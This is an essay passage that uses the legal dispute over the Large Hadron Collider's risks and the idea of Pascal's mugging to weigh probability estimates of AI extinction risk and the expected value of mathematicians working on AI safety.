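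When *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examined the litigation, no court had ruled on whether the critics were right. An American judge had dismissed one suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. Johnson thinks a ruling would have been extremely difficult anyway. Judges normally weigh the harm of stopping a project against the harm of letting it continue, but this method fails when one of the harms is the end of the planet. Expert witnesses would also not have been impartial, because they had careers in physics to protect or feared for their lives.

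A limit on the loss makes the calculation manageable. The world had about seven billion people in 2009, so if the collider had one chance in a billion of killing everyone, the expected toll was seven deaths. At the American value of $10 million per life, that is $70 million, less than one month's share of CERN's operating budget for 2008, which was over $900 million. At one chance in a million, the expected loss would have been $70 billion, which would have been hard to justify for a single experiment. With no limit on the loss, the critics' argument would rule out the collider at either probability, along with any other experiment for which someone could imagine a fatal outcome.

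But a calculated risk of one in a billion is only as reliable as the theory behind it. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the theory is wrong, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is, the risk is about one in a million. Johnson therefore suggests that courts ask questions they are able to judge, such as whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientists made mistakes or neglected something, and whether bias influenced them.

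Physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. AI has no such natural experiment, and many of its experts also have jobs or reputations that depend on the answer. Johnson's questions about bias and neglect apply as much to people who give very low estimates of AI risk as to those who give high ones.

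### How far this applies to AI

Most estimates in the AI debate are too high for the comparison with Pascal. People insure their homes against a 0.5% chance of fire, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says that people misuse the term by applying it to any case with high stakes, regardless of the probability. The optimist's 1% and the sceptics' 0.12% are both far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. Some of the best-known calculations, including those of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, also count only people alive now in reaching their main conclusions, so those conclusions do not depend on an astronomically large future.

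The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a simple version of the insurance argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the effort would surely be worthwhile, because it would save over eight million lives in expectation. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medalist, left mathematical research to work on AI safety and set up an institute for mathematicians to contribute. Gowers joined its advisory panel without knowing how worried to be.

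That number assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of the risk for the optimist but only 1/300 of it for the pessimist. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of whatever risk there is, the optimist would expect them to save about 82,000 lives and the pessimist about 2.5 million. Either would be an excellent return for a small institute. It is harder to say whether mathematicians can achieve even that much, and Tsimerman expects a treaty slowing AI development to have a far larger effect, especially in the short term.

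A large risk can also seem Pascalian because one person can do little about it. If 1,000 mathematicians together lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each would lower it by an average of one in a million, which amounts to about 8,000 expected lives saved. Voting is similar, as the Forum's entry notes. An election can be important even though one vote is very unlikely to decide it. Governments have less reason to worry about this, since a national law can affect a large share of the risk.

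Some effects of individual actions are too small and uncertain to guide anyone. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. Buying the pint might just as easily do harm, and the person asked has no way of finding out. A research programme on AI safety could also backfire, but people can study how it works and change it.

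An estimate, high or low, may also rest on too little thought to be useful. Someone who says "one in a million" after thinking for five minutes is claiming extraordinary confidence. If they admit even a 1% chance that the pessimist's 30% is right, their own estimate should be at least 0.3%. Bostrom's mugger uses the same tactic when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. But a person can check whether the pessimist has good reasons, and checking costs far less than giving up 1% of output. Gowers had avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring, but he responded to uncertainty by starting to read the arguments.
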